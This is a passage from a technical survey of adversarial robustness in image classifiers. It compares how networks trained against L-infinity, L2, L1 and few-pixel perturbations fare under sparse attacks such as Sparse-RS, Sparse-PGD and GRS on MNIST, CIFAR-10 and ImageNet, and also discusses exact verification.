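Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved on these figures by merging the three attacks into one. At each step, their attack tries a move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A network trained against this attack classified 65.2% of digits correctly under an evaluation modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's, compared with their 52.4%. With more attacks and ten restarts, its accuracy fell to 58.4%, while new versions of "max" and "avg" reached 42.1% and 34.9%.

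Their experiments also confirm that joint training easily fails. Nearly all their networks exceeded 50% accuracy when tested only with gradient attacks, and most of the later drop came from the Pointwise attack. "Max" training exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings they tried, whereas training with the merged attack exceeded 50% in about 40% of its settings.

Maini and colleagues found filters with a single non-zero weight in their L-infinity-trained network but not in their L1- or L2-trained ones. But among jointly trained networks, the number of these filters did not consistently predict gradient masking, and a network with more of them could do better against gradient-free attacks. The threshold explanation is therefore well supported for the L-infinity-trained network but less complete for the jointly trained ones.

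Other results are harder to compare. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) used a simpler network without convolutions, which classified only 1.5% of digits correctly under the L-infinity version of AutoAttack after training on the merged attack. A method that also penalizes unequal losses across attacks raised accuracy against a whole set of attacks from 3.4% to 25.9%. *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* (2022) reports a classifier that beats adversarially trained networks by about 15% on average against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, with 94% accuracy on clean digits. All of those attacks were versions of PGD, so the comparison could miss the kind of weakness that gradient-free attacks had exposed.

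An older MNIST classifier by Schott and colleagues resists both dense noise and sparse changes. It learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. The version that first rounds every pixel to black or white classified 77% of digits correctly under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3 and 82% when the attacker could change 12 pixels, but only 39% under L2 attacks. It has no convenient gradient for an attacker to use, so these figures may be too high, even though Schott and colleagues tried a wide range of attacks. The approach also does not scale easily, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

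Rounding and thresholds work on MNIST because few pixels have values near the cut-off, so discarding small differences in brightness loses almost no information. Colour values in photographs are spread over the whole range, so many would lie close to any threshold. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained network shows no such reversal under L1 attacks. Their gradient attack left 19.4% of images correctly classified, while the Pointwise attack left 52.7%.

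## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under few-pixel attacks

L-infinity training affects sparse robustness differently on photographs than on MNIST. L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify most images when an attacker changes 20 pixels, but they are much more robust than undefended networks. On ImageNet, the benefit is smaller and harder to separate from the effects of other differences between the networks.

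The strongest measurements come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, whose attack is Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It also runs the three Sparse-AutoAttack attacks on the same images. The table's last column counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it, which gives the tightest upper bound on robustness. The clean and 8/255 figures are the networks' scores on *RobustBench*, which names each network after the first author of its paper.

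| L-infinity-trained network | Clean images | L-infinity, 8/255 | 20 pixels, GRS | 20 pixels, all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | 90.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Gowal, PreAct ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 58.5% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

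The ResNets are convolutional networks, and the WideResNets are much larger versions of them. XCiT is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other directly.

The WideResNets score 9 to 12 points higher than the two smaller ResNets under the dense attack but slightly lower under the sparse one, although a figure near 3% on 1,000 images is uncertain by about a point in either direction. Zhong and Liu attacked the same four convolutional networks on the whole test set with Sparse-AutoAttack, and all four scored between 5.3% and 6.7%. Among these networks, about ten more points of L-infinity robustness did not improve protection against few-pixel changes.

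### The gain over undefended networks

An attacker who can change 20 pixels reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.0%. L-infinity training appears to add only a few points at this budget because both kinds of network are close to 0%. The difference is much larger when the attacker can change fewer pixels.

With 5 pixels, the attacks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* leave an undefended PreAct ResNet-18 with 5.7% accuracy and the Gowal network, which has the same architecture, with 44.3%. With 10 pixels, their accuracies fall to 0.1% and 22.5%. Zhong and Liu found a similar difference at 10 pixels, with 0.5% for their undefended network and 22.6% to 25.0% for the four L-infinity-trained ones.

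Reducing accuracy to about 21% takes 3 changed pixels for the undefended network and 10 for the Gowal network. Reducing it to about 5% takes 5 and 20 pixels, respectively. L-infinity training therefore gives some protection against sparse attacks on CIFAR-10, since the attacker must change three to four times as many pixels, at least for this architecture. However, a defender who has to withstand 20 or 30 changed pixels gains almost nothing, because the Gowal network's accuracy falls to 0.4% at 30.

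Such a gain may occur because the drop in the network's overall sensitivity outweighs the concentration of the remaining sensitivity on fewer pixels. Neither the shapes of the balls nor a shift in features would predict it alone.

### Two early verdicts

The belief that L-infinity training doesn't help against sparse attacks goes back to two early tests. In 2018, Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on L-infinity attacks, using Mądry and colleagues' method, and attacked it with SparseFool. SparseFool had to change a median of 2.44% of the pixels (about 25), up from 1.27% (about 13) for an undefended ResNet-18. Modas and colleagues called this a slight change and concluded that L-infinity training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations.

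A year later, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein cited the SparseFool result and reported that L-infinity training "does not help" with L0 robustness. They ran four attacks on 500 images per dataset. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the four produced.

| Data and budget | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15 pixels | 3.6% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
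| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 2.2% | 10.8% | 13.8% |

The MNIST row supports Croce and Hein's verdict, but the CIFAR-10 row does not. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network classified about five times as many images correctly under attack as the ordinary one, despite its lower clean accuracy (79.9% compared with 88.4%). Croce and Hein may have judged this gain against their own sparse training, which kept 46.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison also depends on the attack, since under SparseFool alone the ordinary and L-infinity-trained networks would have looked almost equally robust, at 57.0% and 57.6%.

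Both verdicts therefore describe a real gain as negligible. The gain has since grown. Recent L-infinity-trained networks keep more than twice as much accuracy under 10-pixel attacks as the 2019 network, even though the attacks used on them were stronger. Several of them were trained on many generated images, and all have higher clean accuracy, so L-infinity training itself may not have become better at protecting against sparse changes.

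### Networks trained against L2 and L1 perturbations

If sparse attacks exploit uneven sensitivity, training against L2 or L1 perturbations should protect against them better than L-infinity training does. Zhong and Liu's results mostly support this. All the results under attack come from Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | Networks | Clean images | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
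| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, budget 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, budget 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, budget 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |

L1 training protects best at 15 and 20 pixels. At 10 pixels, the best L2-trained networks appear to match it, but the L1-trained networks classify far fewer clean images correctly. Of the images they classify correctly before the attack, the L1-trained networks still get about 57% right afterward, compared with 48% for the best L2-trained network. Zhong and Liu suggest that L1 training helps because L1 attacks already produce fairly sparse changes, and because L1 is the tightest convex approximation of L0.

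Nobody has yet reported running GRS on the two L1-trained networks, and it might lower their figures a little. On the five L-infinity-trained networks, GRS gave figures 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than Sparse-AutoAttack did. A drop of that size would leave the L1-trained networks well ahead.

The advantage of L2 training is less certain. GRS leaves the four L2-trained networks with 6.4% to 11.8% accuracy at 20 pixels, compared with 3.1% to 8.5% for the L-infinity-trained ones, but the two groups also differ in architecture and training method. Sehwag and Wang each have an L-infinity-trained and an L2-trained network with the same architecture in the test, which allows two closer comparisons.

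| Network pair | Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | L2 | 30.6% | 13.8% | 4.9% |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity | 22.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | L2 | 43.1% | 22.1% | 10.2% |

The advantage of L2 over L-infinity training depends on the model pair and the pixel budget. In the Wang pair, L2 training nearly doubles the accuracy at every budget. In the Sehwag pair, it helps at 10 pixels but slightly hurts at 20, where the combination of GRS and Sparse-AutoAttack leaves the L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 with 4.2% accuracy and the L2-trained one with 3.9%.

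The order also changes little if the attacker's changes are counted by colour value instead of by pixel. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest colour values an attacker has to change to make a network misclassify a CIFAR-10 image. The median was 11 for an L-infinity-trained network, 15 for an L2-trained one and 32 for an L1-trained one. When the attack could change up to 24 of an image's 3,072 values, the L-infinity-trained network still classified 23% of the images correctly, the L2-trained one 25% and the L1-trained one 61%.

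### The same contrast under an L1 attack

Tramèr and Boneh tested an L-infinity-trained network on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity and L1 attacks. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but 16.4% when the attacker could also choose an L1 perturbation of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8).

The 16.4% is the accuracy when an attacker uses the better of the two attacks on each image, so accuracy under L1 attacks alone must be at least 16.4%. It is at most 19.4%, the accuracy under the gradient-based L1 attack by itself. An undefended network classified no images correctly under either attack. The L1 results therefore agree with the few-pixel results that L-infinity training gives some protection, but far less than it gives against perturbations within the L-infinity ball used in training.

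The L1-trained network transfers better to the attack it wasn't trained on than the L-infinity-trained network does. It classified 66.2% of images correctly under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks. It trails the L-infinity-trained network by about 18 points under L-infinity attacks but leads it by 47 to 50 points under L1 attacks. At least at these perturbation budgets, someone who could train against only one of the two attacks would lose less accuracy by choosing L1.

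### ImageNet

The networks in the ImageNet tests take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, so fifty pixels are about 0.1% of the image, the same share as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and four L-infinity-trained networks on 1,000 validation images. The figures for clean images are rounded *RobustBench* scores, measured on a different sample. The figures for attacked images are from GRS.

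| Network | Clean images | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Salman, ResNet-18 | 53% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Salman, ResNet-50 | 64% | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Wong, ResNet-50 | 56% | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | 72% | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

At 20 pixels, the ordinary ResNet-50 does about as well as the two L-infinity-trained ones. It is about three points behind one and level with the other, and the three-point gap could be chance on 1,000 images. With all four attacks combined, the three networks keep 15.0%, 16.9% and 14.8% accuracy. At 50 pixels, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s keep about twice as much accuracy as the ordinary one, a difference too large to be chance.

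Accuracy under attack understates the benefit of L-infinity training, because the ordinary network starts with 13 to 21 points more clean accuracy than the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s. Under a 20-pixel attack, the ordinary network still classifies about 22% of the images it originally got right, compared with 30% to 32% for the L-infinity-trained networks. These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit, however. A network that gets fewer images right probably gets mostly the easy ones right, and easy images may also be harder to attack. The best comparison would use only images that all the networks classify correctly before the attack.

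Accuracy under attack differs more between architectures than it does with and without L-infinity training. Salman's ResNet-50 keeps nearly twice as much accuracy as Salman's ResNet-18 at 20 and 50 pixels. The XCiT transformer keeps more than twice as much as any ResNet at 20 pixels and more than three times as much at 50. It also has the highest accuracy at 20 pixels among the L-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10, although two of the others beat it by 11 points under dense noise.

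The comparison doesn't include an ordinary XCiT, so it can't show whether the transformer architecture is responsible for this. Such a network might resist 20 changed pixels just as well, in which case L-infinity training would have contributed nothing, or it might fail like the ordinary ResNet-50. XCiT also differs from the other L-infinity-trained networks in its higher clean accuracy and its training recipe. Some of its lead could also come from the attacks being worse at finding its adversarial images. Combining all four attacks lowers its accuracy at 50 pixels from 26.4% to 23.4%, so GRS alone missed some of those images. But the combined figure for each L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 is 6.1%, so a better attack would have to find many more to close the gap.

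### Comparing budgets across norms

The Wang network's accuracy falls from 67.3% under dense noise to 3.1% under sparse changes. The size of this drop depends on the two attack budgets, and there is no standard way to equate 8/255 in L-infinity with 20 pixels in L0, so the drop alone doesn't measure how much worse the network is at resisting sparse attacks. The Gowal network classifies 58.5% of images correctly at 8/255, compared with 44.3% under a 5-pixel attack and 0.4% under a 30-pixel attack. Its gap between dense and sparse accuracy therefore grows from 14.2 to 58.1 percentage points as the pixel budget increases.

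The number of pixels that matches an L-infinity budget of 8/255 depends on the norm used to measure the largest change each budget allows. Changing every colour value by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or 1.73, so the matching budget is one pixel. In L1, the sizes are 96.4 and 3, so the matching budget is 32 pixels. The Gowal network would look fairly robust to sparse changes at the one-pixel budget and defenceless at the 32-pixel budget.

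Pixel counts aren't comparable between image sizes. Twenty pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.04% of an ImageNet image, where 2% would be about 980 pixels. With 20 pixels changed, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies images correctly more often than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network does, but it fails on more than 99% of images when the attacker changes 0.2% of the pixels.

Visibility doesn't provide a common scale either. People can hardly see a change of 8/255 but easily spot 20 bright dots on a small photograph. They would still give both images their original label, so both budgets meet the basic requirement for a meaningful attack, but we can't use that requirement to rank them.

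A more useful benchmark is the accuracy of a network trained against the same attack budget. Tramèr and Boneh use budgets that are about equally hard for such specialists. L-infinity training reaches 71.0% on L-infinity attacks, and L1 training reaches 66.2% on L1 attacks. The L-infinity-trained network's 16.4% to 19.4% under L1 attacks is therefore a real weakness, not the result of an impossible budget. The same reasoning applies to 20-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on sparse changes keeps 58.0% under GRS. A specialist's score is only a lower bound on what is achievable, and better training would raise it.

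Comparisons between networks under one and the same attack avoid the exchange-rate problem. The statement that L-infinity training raises accuracy at 10 pixels from under 1% to more than 22% needs no conversion between norms. It does need several other things to be equal:

- The networks should share an architecture, training data and training length, and differ only in the perturbations they train on. An ordinary version belongs in every set.
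- The test should cover a range of budgets, because the Sehwag networks change places between 10 and 20 pixels. Göpfert and colleagues argue for such curves in place of single figures.
- The attacks should be equally thorough on every network, since a network that merely confuses one attack would otherwise come out ahead.

The available results only partly meet these conditions. For example, the undefended PreAct ResNet-18 and the Gowal network have the same architecture, but the Gowal network was also trained on generated images. This extra data may account for part of its advantage at 5 and 10 pixels. Training an undefended network on the same images would show how much.

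## One robust model under ten sparse attacks: how weak attacks overstate robustness

The Gowal network, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks, classifies 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When an attacker may change 20 pixels, its measured accuracy ranges from 4.6% to 52.6%, depending on the attack. Zhong and Liu ran seven attacks on all 10,000 test images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also ran seven, on 2,000 of those images. Four attacks appear in both studies.

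| Attack | All 10,000 test images | 2,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 52.6% | – |
| GreedyPixel | – | 49.3% |
| SAIF | 40.4% | – |
| CornerSearch | 26.7% (1,000 images only) | – |
| PGD0 | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| σ-zero | – | 23.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| GRS | – | 4.6% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack (both Sparse-PGD variants and Sparse-RS) | 5.3% | 6.3% |

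For the four attacks that appear in both columns, accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points between the columns, so the choice of images matters far less than the choice of attack. Every figure is an upper bound on the same network's robustness. Someone who tested only with SparseFool would report about ten times the accuracy that remains under Sparse-AutoAttack on the same images.

Computing time doesn't explain the differences. On another CIFAR-10 network, Zhong and Liu needed 750 minutes per 1,000 images for PGD0 and 604 for CornerSearch, but only 59 for Sparse-RS and 42 to 45 for each Sparse-PGD variant.

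### Why sparse attacks are hard to design

When a step takes an L-infinity attack outside the allowed cube, the attack clips only the coordinates that went too far, so it keeps most of its progress. A sparse attack that changes every pixel in a step must then undo the changes to all but 20 of them, which can cancel most of the step's progress. PGD0 works this way and often gets stuck on a poor set of pixels.

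The choice of pixels is also discrete, since each pixel is either in the set or not. The gradient only describes gradual changes, such as small changes in colour. Because the attacker can change so few pixels, each one usually has to change a lot to matter, so adding a new pixel to the set is a large jump.

SparseFool avoids the discrete choice by treating the decision boundary as flat. It finds a nearby misclassified image with an L2 attack and approximates the boundary there with a plane. It then changes the coordinate with the largest weight to move the image towards that plane, and turns to the next coordinate if the first reaches the end of its range. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is only locally flat, so a large change may move the image to where the plane approximates the boundary poorly. The attack then computes a new plane and tries again, which can change more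 pixels. SparseFool also has no fixed pixel limit, and Zhong and Liu report that its success rate drops sharply when they impose one.

GreedyPixel ranks the pixels by the gradient at the clean image and changes them one at a time in that order. It never revises the order, although changing one pixel can alter the gradient at the others.

σ-zero replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation:

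$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

With σ at 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can reduce the count by shrinking small changes. The attack then sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified, which makes the perturbation sparser, and lowers it otherwise.

σ-zero does poorly in the table partly because it minimizes the number of changed colour values, not pixels. Recolouring one pixel completely counts as three changes, so the attack gains nothing by concentrating its changes in few pixels. With the budget of 24 colour values that Cinà and colleagues used, it left their L-infinity-trained network with about 23% accuracy, while Sparse-RS left 27.5% and either variant of Sparse-PGD about 34%. An attack can be among the best for one way of counting and far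 too weak for another.

### Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and their ensemble

Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as a magnitude times a mask:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel, and m is 1 for the 20 selected pixels and 0 for the others. Each pixel also has a continuous score, which makes the choice of pixels accessible to gradient methods. The attack repeats these steps:

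1. Move the colour changes in p by a fixed step, using the sign of the gradient, and keep them in the valid range.
2. Raise or lower each pixel's score according to the gradient.
3. Set m to 1 for the 20 pixels with the highest scores.
4. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask hasn't changed for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

The projected variant updates the colours of only the 20 selected pixels. The unprojected variant updates the colours of all pixels in the image, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a suitable colour. Zhong and Liu describe the projected variant as better at refining a given set of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring new sets. SAIF also splits the perturbation into magnitude and mask but updates them with a different optimization method, which gets stuck on adversarially trained networks.

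Sparse-PGD accepts each new perturbation, even if it moves the network further from a mistake. Sparse-RS doesn't use the gradient, and it keeps a change only if the change brings the network closer to a mistake. It starts from 20 random pixels, with each colour value set to 0 or 1, and repeatedly swaps some of them for other random pixels in random colours. On robust networks, it begins by swapping 16 of the 20 pixels at once and gradually reduces this to one.

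Sparse-RS searches at random without using gradients, so a misleading gradient can't harm it, but the search is slow, especially on large images. On the L-infinity-trained XCiT for ImageNet, with 50 pixels and 10,000 steps, Sparse-RS leaves 40.3% of images correctly classified, compared with 30.5% for the projected Sparse-PGD. On the Gowal network, Sparse-RS does better than either variant of Sparse-PGD. Sparse-AutoAttack runs all three attacks and counts an image as robust only if all three fail.

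GRS combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to help choose swaps and keeps only those that reduce the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong label. In timing tests on three CIFAR-10 networks, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while the attacks in the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds in total.

### How well the gradient predicts a full pixel change

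A simple bound explains why sparse attacks should check their steps. Suppose an attacker changes the colour of pixel i by v, and the gradient of the margin for that pixel is gᵢ. The first-order prediction for the change in the margin is gᵢ · v. If Δm is the true change, then

$$|\Delta m - g_i\cdot v| \;\le\; \tfrac12\lambda_i\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\lambda_i C$$

where C is the number of colour values per pixel and λᵢ measures curvature, the most the gradient can change per unit of change in the pixel.

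To prove this, we use the fact that the true change in the margin is the average slope along the straight path from the old colour to the new one. After a fraction t of the path, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most λᵢt‖v‖, so the slope differs from its starting value by at most λᵢt‖v‖². The average of t from 0 to 1 is one half, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because no colour value can move by more than 1.

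For a colour image, the error can therefore be as large as 1.5 times the curvature λᵢ. If the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.4 and λᵢ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin certainly falls. If λᵢ is 0.5 for the same prediction, the error can reach 0.75, so the margin might rise by as much as 0.35. Comparing two pixels is even harder, because both predictions can be wrong.

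A dense 8/255 perturbation has almost the same L2 size as changing one pixel from black to white, but PGD can build the dense perturbation in steps of 2/255 and recompute the gradient after each one. For the same curvature, the bound on the linear approximation error of each step is a sixteenth of the bound for a single full-size step.

ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, and nobody has estimated λᵢ for them, so the bound doesn't give the actual error. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore measures it. For each network, the paper stops a search before its 1,000th step on 64 images that the search has not yet broken, then tries each possible additional pixel in the colour that the gradient favours. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true changes in the margin, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

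| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nine L-infinity- or L2-trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | −0.09 |
| Two L0-trained, CIFAR-10 | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| Four L-infinity-trained, ImageNet | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | −0.21 |

The Gowal network's correlation is 0.19. For the top 0.1% of candidate pixels, about one per image, the gradient predicted an average fall of 0.46 in the network's margin, but the actual fall was 0.07. On Salman's ImageNet ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.074, but they raised it by 0.020.

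The gradient is more useful for choosing a new pixel's colour, which depends only on the signs of three numbers. On the Gowal network, the colour it indicated was the best of the eight extreme colours in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. The gradient also helps somewhat in choosing pixels on this network. Before step 1,000, swaps chosen using it improved the attack 2.2 times as often as swaps chosen by Sparse-RS.

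How accurately the gradient ranks the already changed pixels by their contribution to the attack helps explain which attack works best on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the gradient's ranking and the pixels' true contributions is at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS wins, including 0.17 on the Gowal network. The pattern doesn't hold on ImageNet, where the correlation is 0.65 for Salman's ResNet-50 but Sparse-RS still beats Sparse-PGD at 50 pixels.

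### The effect of accepting every step

A simplified search problem shows how much it can help to check whether each step improves the attack. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, and the attack succeeds once its 20 pixels include 10 useful ones. If the gradient contains no information about which pixels are useful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps. An attack that makes random swaps and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it keeps the useful pixels it finds and doesn't have to find all 10 at once.

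This was tested on real networks by making GRS accept every swap and changing nothing else in the attack. The share of images it failed to break rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points across five CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet settings. On the Gowal network, accuracy under attack rose from 4.6% to 26.1%, which would make GRS slightly weaker than PGD0. No other change to the method had nearly as large an effect.

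An attack's strength doesn't depend only on its acceptance rule. Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, yet its projected variant reduces the Gowal network's accuracy to 9.4%. The experiment shows how much GRS depends on checking its swaps, but not how much Sparse-PGD would gain from a similar check.

The non-convexity of the L0 ball can't by itself explain why gradient-based sparse attacks fail. Zhong and Liu blame it because projecting a perturbation back onto the ball can send the attack far from the gradient's direction. That may well harm PGD0, but GRS searches the same non-convex set with the same kind of gradient and does better on this network than any attack in Sparse-AutoAttack.

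The problem also differs from the flat gradients in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where threshold filters hide the effect of brightening a dark pixel. The Gowal network's gradient isn't flat and contains some useful information, but it describes the effect of small pixel changes and often gives the wrong size for the effect of a large one. This can happen in any nonlinear network, even if training hasn't obstructed attacks. Both problems make a gradient attack look weaker than a random search, so that result alone doesn't identify the cause.

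The two L0-trained networks, which Zhong and Liu trained on Sparse-PGD attacks, have gradients that tend to rank the most useful pixels below less useful ones. This training may have produced gradients that make Sparse-PGD fail, much as joint training on MNIST led to gradient masking. GRS still does better than Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the more robust of the two networks, although none of the single-pixel measurements gives a reason to expect that network's gradient to help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain why.

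### What weak attacks concealed

Weak attacks can make L-infinity training look like a good defence against sparse changes. At 20 pixels, SAIF leaves an undefended ResNet-18 with 3.2% accuracy and the Gowal network with 40.4%, an apparent gain of 37 points. Sparse-AutoAttack leaves them with 0.0% and 5.3%. An undefended network often fails after three to five changed pixels, so even a poor search usually succeeds when it can change 20. The search has to be much better to succeed against the Gowal network. The gains at 5 and 10 pixels are more reliable because they were measured with the strongest available attacks.

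A weak attack can also hide real differences between training methods. Under CornerSearch, Cui's L-infinity-trained network and an L1-trained network appear about equally robust, with robust accuracies of 33.1% and 32.3%. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, their accuracies fall to 6.1% and 16.9%.

The same caution applies to networks trained against sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu tested one that had learned from PGD0 attacks. It classified 61.1% of images correctly under PGD0, but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. The figures for their own two networks also depend heavily on the attack:

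| Attack at 20 pixels, 2,000 test images | Gowal network | L0-trained, standard | L0-trained, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better variant of Sparse-PGD | 9.4% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 7.2% | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 4.6% | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| GRS and Sparse-AutoAttack combined | 3.8% | 31.9% | 56.3% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. More computation lowers some of the robust accuracies further. A version of GRS without some of its refinements leaves the TRADES network with 58.0% robust accuracy after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000. Two 10,000-step runs of that version from different starting points leave the Gowal network with 3.3%.

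The Gowal network's true robust accuracy on these images lies between 0% and 3.3%, so the remaining uncertainty hardly matters. For the TRADES network, attacks alone show only that the true figure lies between 0% and 55.3%. It may be close to 55.3%, but a better attack could still lower that upper bound substantially, as has already happened with the PGD0-trained network.

### Exact verification for a few pixels

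A verifier could settle the question by proving that no few-pixel change alters the label the network gives an image. Checking every set of pixels separately is impractical, since a 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) checks larger sets, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. If the verifier proves that no change to the pixels in a large set alters the label, the proof also covers every small set within it. If the proof fails, the verifier divides the large set and tries again.

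Each proof relies on linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen computed the worst case of these bounds from the k largest pixel contributions, as one would for a linear classifier. This made the covering method about three times as fast on its hardest problems.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem, in which the verifier fixes one changed pixel at a time. If the network withstands every five-pixel change that includes that pixel, the verifier can discard all sets that contain it. An exact solver handles the remaining cases and either completes the proof or finds an adversarial image.

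They tested eleven small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST on 100 images each. For images that no attack had broken, the verifier proved robustness to five-pixel changes in 86.6% of cases within half an hour each, and to six-pixel changes in 57%. Of all correctly classified images, about 30% had a known five-pixel adversarial example, 61% were provably robust and 9% were unresolved. The attacks therefore overstated these networks' robustness to five-pixel changes by at most nine percentage points.

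Exact results also allow a small comparison that doesn't depend on attacks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen list two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one of them trained with PGD, presumably within an L-infinity ball. The ordinary network withstands all one-pixel changes on 95 of the 98 images it classifies correctly, and the PGD-trained one on 93 of 94. Deng and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two networks against five-pixel changes. The PGD-trained network is robust on exactly 67 of 94 images, and the ordinary one on between 69 and 73 of 98. Both are robust on roughly 70% to 75% of these images, so PGD training made little difference against five-pixel changes, at least for this pair.

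Exact verification can't yet do this for the Gowal network. *FocusBranch* tested a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons on ten images, with a budget of three pixels. The verifier settled four of the five images that no attack had broken. A PreAct ResNet-18 has several hundred thousand neurons, and a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10^41 possible sets of 20 pixels, compared with about 180 million sets of three.

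Randomized ablation proves robustness for larger models by changing how they classify. It hides most of the pixels at random, runs the network on the rest to get a label, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A few changed pixels are hidden in most of the runs, so they can alter only a limited number of votes. The method needs many runs per image, and its guarantee covers the voting procedure rather than the original network on the full image.

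## Sparse attacks with a limit on each pixel's change

If L-infinity training fails against sparse attacks because the attacks change individual pixels by large amounts, capping these changes should restore the advantage of L-infinity-trained networks over undefended ones.

The overlap between the balls explains part of this. A 20-pixel attack capped at 8/255 stays inside the L-infinity ball used in training, so the Gowal network should classify at least about 58.5% of images correctly under it, compared with 3.8% when the pixels can take any colour. But a cap also weakens the attack on an undefended network, so a fair test has to compare both kinds of network at the same cap, including caps above 8/255.

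### An L1 budget with a cap on each coordinate

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget B fixed and tightened a cap c on each coordinate. The attacker can use any perturbation that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

Without a cap, c is 1. The caps halved at each step from 64/255 to 2/255, and the main budgets for total change were 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. With a budget of 4, an attacker can move 4 coordinates across their whole range, about 32 coordinates by 32/255, or 510 coordinates by 2/255. A tighter cap forces the attacker to spread the same total change over more coordinates.

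Shirian and colleagues built the cap into three existing L1 attacks. APGD is Croce and Hein's corrected attack, SLIDE is Tramèr and Boneh's gradient attack, and FMN searches for the smallest perturbation that works. After each step, the capped attack replaces its proposed perturbation v with the nearest allowed one, z:

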